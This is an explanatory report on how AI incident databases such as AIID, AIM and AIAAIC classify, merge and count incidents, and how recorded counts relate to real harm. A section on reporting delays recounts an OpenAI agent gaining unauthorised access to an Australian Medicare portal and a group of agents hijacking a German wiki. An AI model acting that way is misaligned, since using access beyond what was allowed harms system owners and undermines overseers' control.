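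If people code the sample under the old scheme and a language model codes it under the new one, the ratio will combine the effect of changing the definition with the effect of changing the annotator. Users may want this combined ratio when a repository changes both at once, but they can't tell from it how much each change contributed.

Even a good ratio corrects only totals. It can't show which five incidents left the category or which 20 joined it, so someone studying individual cases needs both the old and new labels.

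### The case for stability and the case for revision

Stable categories let researchers study whether a type of harm is becoming more common, and let others repeat the analysis later. They also give annotators time to learn the definitions. Frequent revisions are especially damaging for AI repositories because their data series are short. If AIID changed a category every two years, it would never have more than two years of comparable data in that category.

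But keeping a poor category can make the numbers useless, even if they stay consistent. If "chatbots" covers both a program that gives opening hours and one that can transfer control of an account, the total won't help anyone decide which permissions to restrict. Revisions can also correct mistakes. AIM's classifier got the old harm types wrong 43% of the time, so nobody gains from preserving them.

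Whether to update categories or keep them stable depends on how the data will be used. A security team looking for similar failures needs current categories and can ignore trends, while a government that wants to know whether a law reduced harm needs the same definition before and after the law. A repository can serve both if curators keep a few basic fields fixed, such as the date and whether harm occurred, and revise the more detailed ones.

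Splitting a category is safer than redrawing its boundary. If curators divide "chatbots" into those that only converse and those that can also act, users can add the two together to recover the old total. If curators move some chatbots into an "agents" category that also includes other software, the old total is lost unless they keep the original labels.

### What each repository keeps

Four practices make revisions less damaging. Dated snapshots preserve the data a study used, and change logs show where a revision may have broken the series. Keeping the old labels lets users compare individual records. Double coding, in which the same records are coded under both the old and new categories, measures how much the revision changed the totals.

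| Collection | Dated snapshots | Change log | Old labels | Double coding after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Yes, as downloads | Version history for the guide; notes on some records | First CSET labels online; merged tags redirect | None announced |
| AIM | None described | Page on the old method; later label changes undated | Unclear | None described |
| AIAAIC | Unclear | Two dated versions of its taxonomy paper | Unclear | None described |
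| AVID | Unclear | Announcement of the 2026 relaunch | Original taxonomy still available | None described |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Numbered versions | Update notes | Unclear | None described |
| MIT tracker | Unclear | June 2026 report on planned changes | An earlier set probably survives on AIID | Human-reviewed sample planned, but no comparison of old and new schemes |
| Agent Incident Registry | Frozen data from September 2026 | Record of merges; versioned crosswalk | Earlier security codes kept beside newer ones | None described |

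CSET's use of two annotators for each incident doesn't count as double coding here, because both used the same taxonomy.

AIID's snapshots are the most useful protection outside researchers currently have. Atherton and McGregor advise anyone studying tags over time to record the download date, since later merges can alter the totals. A researcher can compare two snapshots to separate newly added incidents from old ones that editors have retagged. In its taxonomy policy, AIID also asks contributors to give each category a unique identifier, which helps when a name changes, but it doesn't ask for version numbers or a change log.

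None of these collections appears to have published a comparability ratio. Repositories that use language models should be able to produce one fairly cheaply by running the old and new methods on the same records, without paying people to read them twice. They need to do this before the AI company retires the old model, because they may not be able to run the old method afterward. AIID would need human annotators for its own tags. At 15 minutes per record for each scheme, coding 200 incidents under both would take 100 hours.

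## Comparing and merging the databases

In the self-harm search by Mengesha and colleagues, AIM had more than six times as many matches as AIID for 2025. But without duplicates and composite stories, AIM had three individual cases and AIID, the smaller database, had six. These counts are not quite comparable, because the description of AIID's six cases includes suicidal thoughts and the description of AIM's three does not.

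### Five steps to a fair comparison

1. **Align the definitions.** Write one test for what counts, and apply it to every record instead of relying on each database's own label.
2. **Align the periods.** Download both databases on the same day and use the same range of event dates.
3. **Match the unit.** Decide whether to count events, victims or something else.
4. **Remove duplicates,** first within each database and then between them.
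5. **Compare categories** through a crosswalk, or relabel the records under one scheme.

Analysts merging the databases need to choose a unit to count, such as campaigns or victims, before they look for duplicates. Otherwise they can't tell whether a record of a deepfake campaign and a record of one of its victims are duplicates.

The first step can remove many records, because AIAAIC accepts controversies and AIM lists hazards. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) object to an AIAAIC entry about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI application caused the smog. AIID's rules would probably exclude the entry too, so keeping it would make AIAAIC look better at finding incidents when AIAAIC only has a wider scope.

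Comparing the sizes of growing databases can mislead if the counts come from different dates. *AI for All* (2024) combined AIID and AIAAIC to study incidents related to diversity and inclusion. It used 575 incidents collected from AIAAIC in March 2023 and 551 collected from AIID that July, an apparent gap of 24. AIID then grew by about 11 incidents a month until May 2024. If it had grown at the same pace between March and July 2023, it would have had about 510 incidents in March, and the gap on that date would have been about 65.

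The same researchers read the incidents from both databases and sorted them all into "related", "not related" and "more information required". This was a good approach because they didn't have to convert one set of labels into another.

Most people who merge AIID and AIAAIC will have to do something similar, because the two have few fields in common. Agarwal and Nene found six: the identifier, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Their later paper on a standard schema treats AIAAIC as having no incident summary, which would leave five. None of these fields describes the harm. AIID names the harmed parties but has no standard field for country or sector, while AIAAIC has fields for country and sector but doesn't name the harmed parties. When Agarwal and Nene looked, AIAAIC also shared its harm labels only with premium members.

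### Finding the same event in two databases

Records that cite the same article are the easiest duplicates to find. But two databases may cite different articles about the same event, so the next step is to search for names, as when removing duplicates within AIM. The date window should be wide, perhaps a year or more, because the databases may date the event differently. Software can propose likely pairs, but a person should check them.

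Because one AIID record may match several AIM entries, keeping a table of matches is better than deleting rows. Other researchers can then check the matches, and analysts can use the table to measure the overlap between the databases, which they need to estimate how many events both missed.

### A crosswalk for non-consensual sexual images

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Almendralejo, Spain. In 2023, secondary school students used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photos of female classmates into fake nude images, which spread through messaging groups.

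The table shows where the case would fit in four schemes. The placements are based on the category names and definitions and are not official labels.

| Scheme | Categories that fit the images | Other cases that fit those categories |
|---|---|---|
| CSET labels on AIID | Detrimental content; rights violation; involving a minor | Scam emails; wrongful arrests; a robot injuring a child |
| AIM harm types | Psychological; reputational; human or fundamental rights | Self-harm after chatbot conversations; false accusations by a chatbot; biased welfare decisions |
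| AIAAIC harm types | Psychological; reputational; human rights and civil liberties | Compulsive use of an app; defamation; wrongful arrests |
| MIT domains | Malicious actors and misuse: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Investment scams; voice-clone fraud |

The crosswalk is many-to-many because one kind of harm fits several categories in three of the schemes, and every category also includes unrelated harms. An analyst who added up AIM's three harm types could count each set of images three times and also include every false accusation and biased welfare decision. The analyst could not calculate the number of image cases from those totals.

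The MIT scheme gives each incident only one subdomain, but the choice can be unclear. The Almendralejo case belongs under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", because that subdomain's definition gives humiliating or sexual imagery as an example. But a coder could instead choose "exposure to toxic content", whose definition mentions child sexual abuse material. Because the fraud subdomain also covers ordinary scams, a rise in that category in the MIT tracker may be partly due to sexual deepfakes.

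Similar subjects can cause false matches. The AI Incident Database has a record of an Amazon Echo playing pornography when a child asked for a song, and another about child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. Both involve children and sexual content, but neither involves someone using AI to make a sexual image of a particular person.

AIID's CSET labels also don't cover recent cases. The database records allegations that students at Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania made hundreds of sexualised deepfakes. The case became public in late 2024, after CSET's annotators had stopped work, so a search by CSET label would probably not find it.

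A crosswalk like this is useful for finding candidate incidents. To count the ones that qualify, someone has to read each candidate and answer a single question, such as whether anyone used AI to make or alter a sexual image of an identifiable person without their consent.

### The study of 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues relabelled records from three databases under their own scheme. Of their 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. They filed the Almendralejo images under "representation, dignity and social identity", reasoning that the harm lay in how the images showed the girls to others.

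The paper reports a further search for candidate incidents in court filings, regulators' announcements, vulnerability disclosures and media reports, but every incident in the final set comes from the three databases. It doesn't give the search terms, the search dates or the number of candidates rejected, so nobody could repeat the search from the paper alone.

An incident qualified if AI was materially involved, at least one affected person was under 18, and the report contained enough detail to label a harm and a failure. The team excluded speculation without an observed event. It kept 112 incidents for which it could not label any harm to an individual. Two of these had no label for wider harm either, so they seem to fail the third condition.

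AIM's composite stories are hard to judge under these rules. One entry, OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Harmful Content and Privacy Risks* (2025), covers tests of several chatbot toys by consumer groups and researchers. The entry's machine-written explanation refers to "direct harm", but the summary doesn't identify a harmed child. Jiao and colleagues define an incident as a discrete event or episode, and annotators might disagree about whether the tests count as an episode.

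The team excluded duplicates but doesn't explain how it found them. It also warns that repositories "may record related events separately" and that its totals are not counts of distinct failures. Some duplicates probably remain, mostly from AIM, which supplied 86% of the set. If AIM's share averaged two entries per event, and there were no other duplicates, the 1,331 incidents would be about 760 events.

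Two coders labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a flag for plausible worst-case harm. Jiao and colleagues call the agreement on harm categories acceptable and the agreement on failure modes and the worst-case flag moderate, and they treat every finding about failure modes as provisional.

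One of those findings is the paper's main one, that harm to children occurs mostly alongside misuse and failures of deployment and governance, rather than defects in models. The coders labelled 779 incidents as involving a deployment or organisational failure, 297 as involving misuse, 196 as involving a fault in the model's behaviour and 59 as involving a privacy failure. This broad pattern is probably more reliable than the score of 0.67 suggests, because the coders disagreed most about whether a case broke a social norm or a regulation, and whether a use was improper or malicious. Both labels in each pair belong to the same broad group, so choosing one over the other would not change the group totals.

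The coding rule is a bigger problem because it gives each incident one primary failure, the one closest to the harm. For Almendralejo, the team coded malicious use as the primary failure and listed the tool's availability without any restriction on depicting identifiable minors as a contributing failure. If the team had coded the earliest preventable failure instead, it might have attributed many more incidents to faults in the technology.

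The paper has no breakdown by database, so it doesn't show whether the findings hold within each one. The totals do show that deployment failures are a majority within AIM, because even if all 188 incidents from AIAAIC and AIID were deployment failures, AIM would still have 591 among its 1,143 incidents (52%). The totals can't establish whether the same is true of the other two databases.

The ranking of harms is less certain. Representation and dignity leads psychological harm by 475 incidents to 409, but the 188 incidents from the smaller databases could account for that lead, so psychological harm might be the most common type in AIM. Another researcher could probably settle this by separating the sources in the public dataset.

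### Why 600 labour incidents and 57 are not comparable

*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) studied how well AIM and AIID represent harm to workers. It found 600 incidents in AIM and 57 in AIID, but the two counts measure different things.

| | AIM: 600 incidents | AIID: 57 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 2023 to 1 August 2024 | Everything in the database on 1 August 2024 |
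| Place | United States | No restriction |
| How the study found them | AIM's stakeholder label "workers" | Keyword searches, then human judgement |
| Possible future harm | Included | Excluded if only speculative |
| People who build AI | Included | Incidents about the internal management of AI companies excluded |

AIM marked 35% of the 600 as future threats. Removing them would leave about 390, and removing duplicates would reduce the figure further. But limiting AIID's 57 to American cases from the same 19 months would reduce that number too, so the corrected ratio could be larger or smaller than the original ten to one.

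The gap also reflects how the databases organise their records. AIM's software labels entries by affected stakeholder, so users can retrieve labour cases by choosing "workers" from a menu. But they must accept the software's category, which covers both people whose jobs AI replaces and engineers under pressure to build it. Ledford downloaded the data three months before the OECD changed AIM's method, so the same search today might not return the same 600 results.

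AIID had no direct way to filter for workers, so Ledford searched the full text of 3,545 reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", and found matches in 126 of the 721 incidents. Ledford kept an incident only if a matching report showed that AI had already contributed to harm or risk in the workplace, which left fewer than half of the 126.

Individual keywords worked poorly. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but they made up only about a tenth of the 57 labour incidents in the final set. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which 11 were about labour, since the word also appears in stories about consumer settlements. "Workplace", the term that matched the most labour incidents, matched only 22 of the 57. AIID could contain more than 57 labour incidents, because the study didn't check incidents that matched none of the terms.

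A fair comparison would apply Ledford's human test to both databases, starting with AIM's roughly 390 entries about present harm. That would take longer than choosing a label from a menu, but 390 entries is manageable.

### Pooling 9,705 entries

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studies how companies, courts and others respond to AI incidents. It combines 1,200 entries from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM, using one news article for each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the responses and sorted them into 32 types. Of these, 23 came from an existing MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce risk, and the team added nine, including lawsuits, compensation, switching off a feature and denial.

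The team acknowledges that the databases define incidents differently, but pools them because all three "document actual or potential harm caused by AI systems". That is true, but it would justify pooling almost any records about AI. A better test is whether the three sets give similar results, and the paper provides the figures needed to check this.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,200 | 1,478 | 7,027 |
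| Entries with no response found | 64 (5%) | 260 (18%) | 2,479 (35%) |
| Classified entries with at least one of the nine added types | 80.5% | 76.9% | 79.5% |

The model was nearly seven times as likely to find no response in an AIM entry as in an AIID entry. Errors by the model probably don't explain this, because a second model checked a random sample of 100 entries and agreed with all 26 "no response" results. More likely, AIM includes more entries with nothing to respond to, such as forecasts and product announcements. The model was also supposed to return "no response" if an article didn't describe an AI incident.

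Pooling the databases hides this difference. In the combined data, 29% of entries have no response, a figure that doesn't describe any of the three databases. It is closest to AIM's figure only because 72% of the entries come from AIM. If each database had equal weight, the share would be 19%.

Among entries with a response, the databases look much more alike. The added types appear in about four-fifths of classified entries in each database, and an investigation of the incident is the most common response in all three. So Popchanovska and colleagues can reasonably conclude that these types of response are common in media reports about AI incidents. They report most results separately for each database, so this conclusion depends little on pooling the databases.

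The pooled data still contain duplicates between databases. All three databases have a record of an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The article from AIAAIC reports that a tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, and the one from AIID adds that the airline said it would comply. According to the article from AIM, Air Canada promised to update the chatbot but did not grant the refund. This one event therefore appears three times, with three different accounts of the response. Linking the records would have corrected the count and given a fuller history of the case.

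Some researchers use a single database instead of merging several, which avoids duplicates between sources and keeps the rules consistent. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used only AIID because its data were the easiest to analyse, and described it as "representative of the core data in both" AIID and AIAAIC. But Popchanovska and colleagues found no response in 18% of AIAAIC's entries and only 5% of AIID's, so AIID may not represent AIAAIC well on some questions.

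### Estimating what both databases missed

One could use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many events are in neither, with a method called capture–recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

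Health researchers apply the same idea to lists of patients. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) deals with disease registries, and cites earlier work on cancer, HIV and tuberculosis. The basic formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of cases on both.

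Suppose database A has 200 incidents, database B has 100, and 40 are in both. (These numbers are invented.) Database A then has 40% of B's incidents. If A also has 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 × 100 / 40 = 500. The two databases together have 200 + 100 − 40 = 260 different incidents, so about 240 are in neither.

The formula assumes that an incident's presence in one database makes it no more or less likely to be in the other. This assumption fails when the databases draw on the same news coverage. For example, if there are 500 incidents, of which 100 received wide coverage and 400 received little, both databases are more likely to include the 100 widely covered ones.

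| | Wide coverage | Little coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| In database A | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| In database B | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| In both | 48 | 12 | 60 |

The databases are the same size as before, but the overlap has risen from 40 to 60 because both contain so many of the famous cases. The formula now gives 200 × 100 / 60, or about 333, which is a third too low.

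Incidents that never reach the news make the estimate worse. If there were another 500 such incidents, neither database could include them, so the overlap would stay the same. The formula would still give 333, although the true total would be 1,000.

Copying between databases has a similar effect. In May 2024, AIID credited AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 of its incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene. Those incidents are presumably in both databases because one supplied the other, so they can't help estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered. The MIT tracker would not work as a second list, because all its incidents come from AIID and the formula would therefore give an estimate of zero incidents missed by AIID.

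*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a dataset of air accidents that its makers had planned to check against two global compilations. They dropped the plan because they had already used both compilations to build the dataset, and they add that modelling the dependence between the lists would not solve the problem.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If an analyst recognises only 30 of the 40 real matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 500 to 667. Duplicates within a database can also raise it by making that list too long. So can different admission rules, because an incident that only one database accepts can never be in the overlap. An estimate from AIID and AIM could therefore be too high or too low until someone completed the first four steps of a fair comparison. After that, it would probably be too low, because both databases rely on the same news.

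The method could fail badly in a case like the self-harm search. If all three of AIM's individual cases for 2025 were also among AIID's six, the formula would estimate a total of 6 × 3 / 3 = 6, implying that AIID contained every case in the United States that year. It is safer to count each incident on the two lists once and report the result, 260 in the first invented example, as a minimum.

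## From incident counts to claims about harm

A list that counts each known incident once gives a minimum for the number of AI incidents. It doesn't show how much harm AI causes in total, or whether that harm is growing. To estimate either, an analyst has to consider how many harms go unrecorded and how much people use the systems involved.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to appear in a public database. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes is one of their examples of a harm that rarely gets through. The table follows such a case, and the details in the last column are invented.

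| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit-scoring case could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | Each applicant sees one refusal and no pattern |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | Applicants blame a strict bank manager |
| Recording | Someone documents the harm and the document survives | The lender deletes the scores when it replaces the model |
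| Disclosure | The document reaches someone who will report it | The lender's auditors find the pattern and tell only the board |
| Capture | A database's editors or software find the report | A local newspaper covers the story in a language that editors don't search |
| Scope | The report meets the database's inclusion rule | The article describes a general pattern without a specific event |

Differences in how often cases pass each filter multiply into a much larger difference in the number of records. Suppose two types of harm each happen 10,000 times a year. If cases of the first type pass each of six filters 80% of the time, 0.8⁶, or 26%, reach the database, producing 2,621 records. If cases of the second type pass each filter 40% of the time, 0.4⁶, or 0.4%, reach it, producing 41 records. The first type has 64 times as many records even though both are equally common.

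Curators control only the last two filters. If they found every report and admitted every genuine case, the totals would rise to 4,096 and 256, and the first harm would still have 16 times as many records as the second.

In practice, a single filter can remove more cases than in this example. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If victims of AI scams behave similarly, about 19 in 20 of them don't complain to either.

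Press-based databases may miss many incidents that mandatory reporting would capture. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and Mengesha and colleagues found 1,021 such reports for 2025. AIID had 362 incidents of every kind for that year, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The crash total includes some duplicates, and many of the crashes would fail AIID's but-for test because another driver was at fault. Even so, US regulators received nearly three times as many reports about this one use of AI as AIID had incidents worldwide.

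### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the dates of the breach, its discovery and OpenAI's notice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
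|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing earlier activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible, Services Australia | 84 |
| 24 September | News outlets are reporting the breach | 98 |

The delay before mid-August occurred at the detection filter, because OpenAI didn't yet know what its agent had done. The delay over the next 26 days or so occurred at the disclosure filter. OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

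The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that Australia's planned AI laws may require companies to report security breaches by their products. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 26 days but not the first 58, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't found.

Delays like this make recent months look safer than they were. AIID's rules would date the incident to 18 June, but anyone counting June's incidents in early September from news reports would have missed it. Mengesha and colleagues' software allows for late reports by leaving a three-month gap before the search date. If run monthly, it would not have counted June until about the start of October, a week after the breach was in the news.

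An editor might also have excluded the breach as out of scope. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The editor would therefore have to decide whether unauthorised access to a government system is itself a harm.

In another case, a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in 2026, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. Nobody outside the AI companies can tell how many similar cases have stayed private.

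### Which countries, companies and harms appear most

Agarwal and Nene's 2025 paper has the most detailed tallies of who and what appears in AIID and AIAAIC, but its counts date from 5 May 2024. Time magazine reported changes in types of harm up to 2025, using a tool that sorts incidents with a language model.

| Subject | Database and date | Most common entries |
|---|---|---|
| Country | AIAAIC, May 2024 (905 incidents) | United States 424 (47%); United Kingdom 59; China 53; India 21; Canada 18 |
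| Sector | AIAAIC, May 2024 | Media, entertainment, sport and arts 193 (21%); automotive 86; politics 75; technology 60 |
| Deployer | AIID, May 2024 (657 incidents) | Tesla 39; Facebook 36; Google 28; Amazon 21; OpenAI 20; Cruise 12 |
| News source | AIID, May 2024 | The Guardian 143 reports; The Verge 95; The New York Times 94; The Washington Post 71 |
| Type of harm | Incidents classified by AI, to 2025 | Malicious use up eightfold since 2022; misinformation and discrimination down in 2025 |

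India has about four times as many people as the United States but a twentieth as many entries in AIAAIC, so the United States has more than 80 times as many entries per person. Some of this gap may be real, because Americans may use more AI or use it in riskier ways, but the country tally can't show how much of it comes from differences in use and how much from greater attention to incidents in the United States.

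Company counts have the same problem. Cruise operated a few hundred robotaxis in a handful of American cities, yet it had more than half as many recorded incidents as Amazon or OpenAI. Robotaxis may be riskier than online shopping, but anyone can also film a robotaxi that stalls on a public street. Atherton and McGregor warn that company totals also depend on how editors tag cases.

Agarwal and Nene found that the most common news sources in AIID were American or European. The eight they list are all based in the United States or Britain, publish mainly in English, and together supplied 632 reports. When Ledford searched AIID three months later, it had 3,545 reports, so those eight outlets probably accounted for almost a fifth of the total.

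The drop in discrimination reports in 2025 is weak evidence that AI systems discriminated less. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that software made the decision, while the victim of a deepfake scam may be able to show the video to a reporter. Reporters with a steady supply of scam stories may also spend less time looking for discrimination that nobody has complained about.

### How press attention has moved

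*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), published on AIID's blog in July 2024, used software to group AIID's news reports by the similarity of their text. The three were business students at George Washington University, and they describe the work as preliminary.

The few reports from 2015 and 2016 were mainly about racism and sexism in search results, though robots and self-driving cars were also prominent. After 2018, coverage of self-driving cars kept growing while coverage of robots fell. By 2019, journalists had turned to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023.

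Chen and colleagues suggest that reports of robot accidents fell after 2018 because journalists shifted their focus, not because robots became much safer. Their data can't rule out a real fall in accidents, because they include no count of robots in use or of unreported accidents.

AIID also took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to data collection rather than a decline in incidents. The number of incidents in the database more than doubled that year, so editors were probably adding older events while collecting relatively few new ones. Whether a chart shows a dip or a sharp rise in 2022 therefore depends on whether it counts reports by publication date or incidents by date of entry.

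### Separating the press from the curators

Reporters introduce bias when they choose which events to cover, and curators add more when they choose where to look and what to admit. These biases need different remedies. For example, more searching by AIID's editors won't find an article about an event that no newspaper covered.

The Kosovo cases in AIID show how a curator's choice can affect incident counts. Atherton noticed reports about manipulated media around an election there, then searched local coverage for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton put 14 of them in the group for political influence operations, which is the second largest, with 25 incidents. Without these 14, the group would have 11 incidents and drop to joint sixth.

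Local outlets had published these stories before Atherton looked for them, but AIID had missed them. The search made AIID's record of Kosovo more complete, but it also made Kosovo look unusually prone to AI incidents, because no one searched as hard in most other small countries.

Such searches can also add incidents to past years. For the February to April roundup, Atherton had searched news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans. The new records included four deepfake scams from Croatia and three from Bulgaria, all from 2023 or 2024. An analyst who downloaded AIID before and after this work would find different totals for those years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that AIID's figures for past years keep changing.

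AIID's reliance on one person has grown enough to affect trends. Agarwal and Nene found that Atherton had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents by May 2024, or 23%. By spring 2026, AIID credited him with 902 of 1,460. If the two tallies count the same thing, he supplied 753 of the 803 incidents added in between, or 94%. AIID may credit him for some cases that other people noticed first, but changes in his available time, interests and search methods could still have affected the later records much more than the earlier ones.

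Comparing databases can help identify the source of a bias. A bias in the press should affect every database that relies on the news, whereas the effect of one editor's searches should appear mainly in that editor's database. Researchers could also take a random sample of countries and have people who read the local language search for incidents in each country for the same number of hours. That would remove much of the difference in curators' effort, though differences in press coverage would remain. Using the overlap between databases to estimate the number of unseen incidents doesn't solve the problem, because the databases share the biases of the press.

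### Splitting a count into three parts

The number of records in a year depends on three quantities:

records = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × recording rate

Here exposure is the number of uses, and the recording rate is the share of harms that pass all six filters. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a database has 20 records in the first year and 60 in the second. The last three rows show different ways this could happen.

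| | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Harms | Recording rate | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Second year: more use, more recording | 20 million | 1 | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| Second year: a more dangerous system | 10 million | 3 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Second year: a safer, more popular system | 40 million | 0.5 | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |

In the second row, the count triples because use has doubled and the recording rate has risen 1.5-fold (2 × 1.5 = 3). The system is no more dangerous than before. In the last row, the count also triples, even though each use has become half as dangerous.

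Small improvements at each filter can raise the share of harms recorded 1.5-fold. If each of the six filters passes 52% of the harms that reach it, about 2% of all harms reach the database. If each passes 56%, about 3% do. Nobody would be likely to notice such a small improvement at any one filter.

The same small change could explain all of the recent rise in AIID's annual count. Help Net Security gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The true increase in recorded incidents may be smaller if the 2024 figure leaves out cases that editors added later.

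These calculations show that a count alone is consistent with many different explanations, so they don't establish that AI harm has stayed the same. Defending any one explanation requires separate evidence about at least two of the three quantities.

### The OECD's rise from 92 to 324 a month

The best-known trend in AIM comes from the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026). AIM's monthly count rose about 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, from 92 to 324, while its share of AI news stayed flat or fell slightly. On AIM's page, the OECD says that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news".

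If the share stayed flat, AI news of all kinds must also have grown about 3.5-fold. The share therefore corrects for general growth in coverage, which is one important part of the recording rate. If newspapers hire more technology reporters, or AIM's news platform adds more outlets, stories about AI harm and other AI stories may rise together and leave the share unchanged. The flat share is good evidence that journalists did not turn to AI harm much faster than to AI in general. It also makes the 3.5-fold rise a poor basis for claiming that AI systems became 3.5 times as harmful.

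But a share of news can't show the rate of harm, because the number of news stories doesn't measure how much people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues collected figures showing that ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold, from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. If harm per user had halved over that time, total harm would still have tripled. The share of news could stay flat whether each use became more dangerous or less.

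A boom in business news can also hide a growing interest in harm, because it lowers the share of AI stories that concern incidents. Suppose 100 of 2,000 AI stories a month, or 5%, concern incidents. A few years later, 350 of 7,000 monthly stories do, so the share is still 5%. But if 2,000 of the later stories are about investment in data centres, a subject that barely existed before, incidents make up 7% of the rest.

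Newsrooms also have limited space and lose interest in familiar stories. The first deepfake of a finance minister promoting a fake investment may get national coverage, while the fiftieth may get none. Incidents as a share of AI news could then stay flat or fall as the number of victims rises, because dividing by the amount of AI news can't account for harms that went unreported.

Part of the change in either series may also come from AIM's switch to a new method in November 2024.

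The OECD also sorted the cases into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and classified coverage of them as increasing, intermittent or declining. These patterns describe each theme's share of the total, so a "declining" theme may still have a growing number of cases. If a theme's share halved while the total rose 3.5-fold, the theme would have about 75% more cases than before.

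### A question, an estimate and an option to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate exposure and harm separately before judging a trend. An analyst starts with a "monitoring question" of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Their question about chatbots and self-harm has these parts:

- **Subject (S):** conversations between US users and chatbots
- **Opportunity (O):** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
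- **Risk event (R):** the chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them
- **Timeframe (T):** a calendar year

If the question's subject were teenagers and its risk event were death, the analyst would need different data and might find a different trend. Writing the question first makes it harder to choose a definition that suits the data.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence that is available.

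1. **Direct measurement.** An authoritative source gives the number, as with mandatory crash reports.
2. **Proxy measures.** The analyst combines several partial sources. Incident databases provide a lower bound for harm, because there can't be fewer harms than people have already recorded.
3. **Expert judgement.** Specialists suggest a plausible range.
4. **Abstention.** The analyst gives no estimate if the experts can't agree or if their range spans more than a factor of 100.

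If the evidence is good enough, the analyst compares the growth in harm with the growth in exposure and assigns one of four trajectories. Confidence in the result can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

| | Harm per unit of exposure rises | Harm per unit of exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

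These names describe the direction of a trend, not the scale of the harm. A "mitigating" harm can hurt more people every year if use grows faster than safety improves, and a "receding" one can still be very common. If the analyst can't establish either trend, the label is "unclassifiable", which Mengesha and colleagues treat as a finding about the evidence. This label at least helps prevent readers from mistaking missing data for an absence of harm.

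### The result for chatbots and self-harm

No source provides a count of the conversations the question covers, so the team used proxies. It first estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied this percentage to every chatbot, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

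OpenAI had also published test results on how often its models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations of this kind. The team simplified these results to 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold rise |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold rise |
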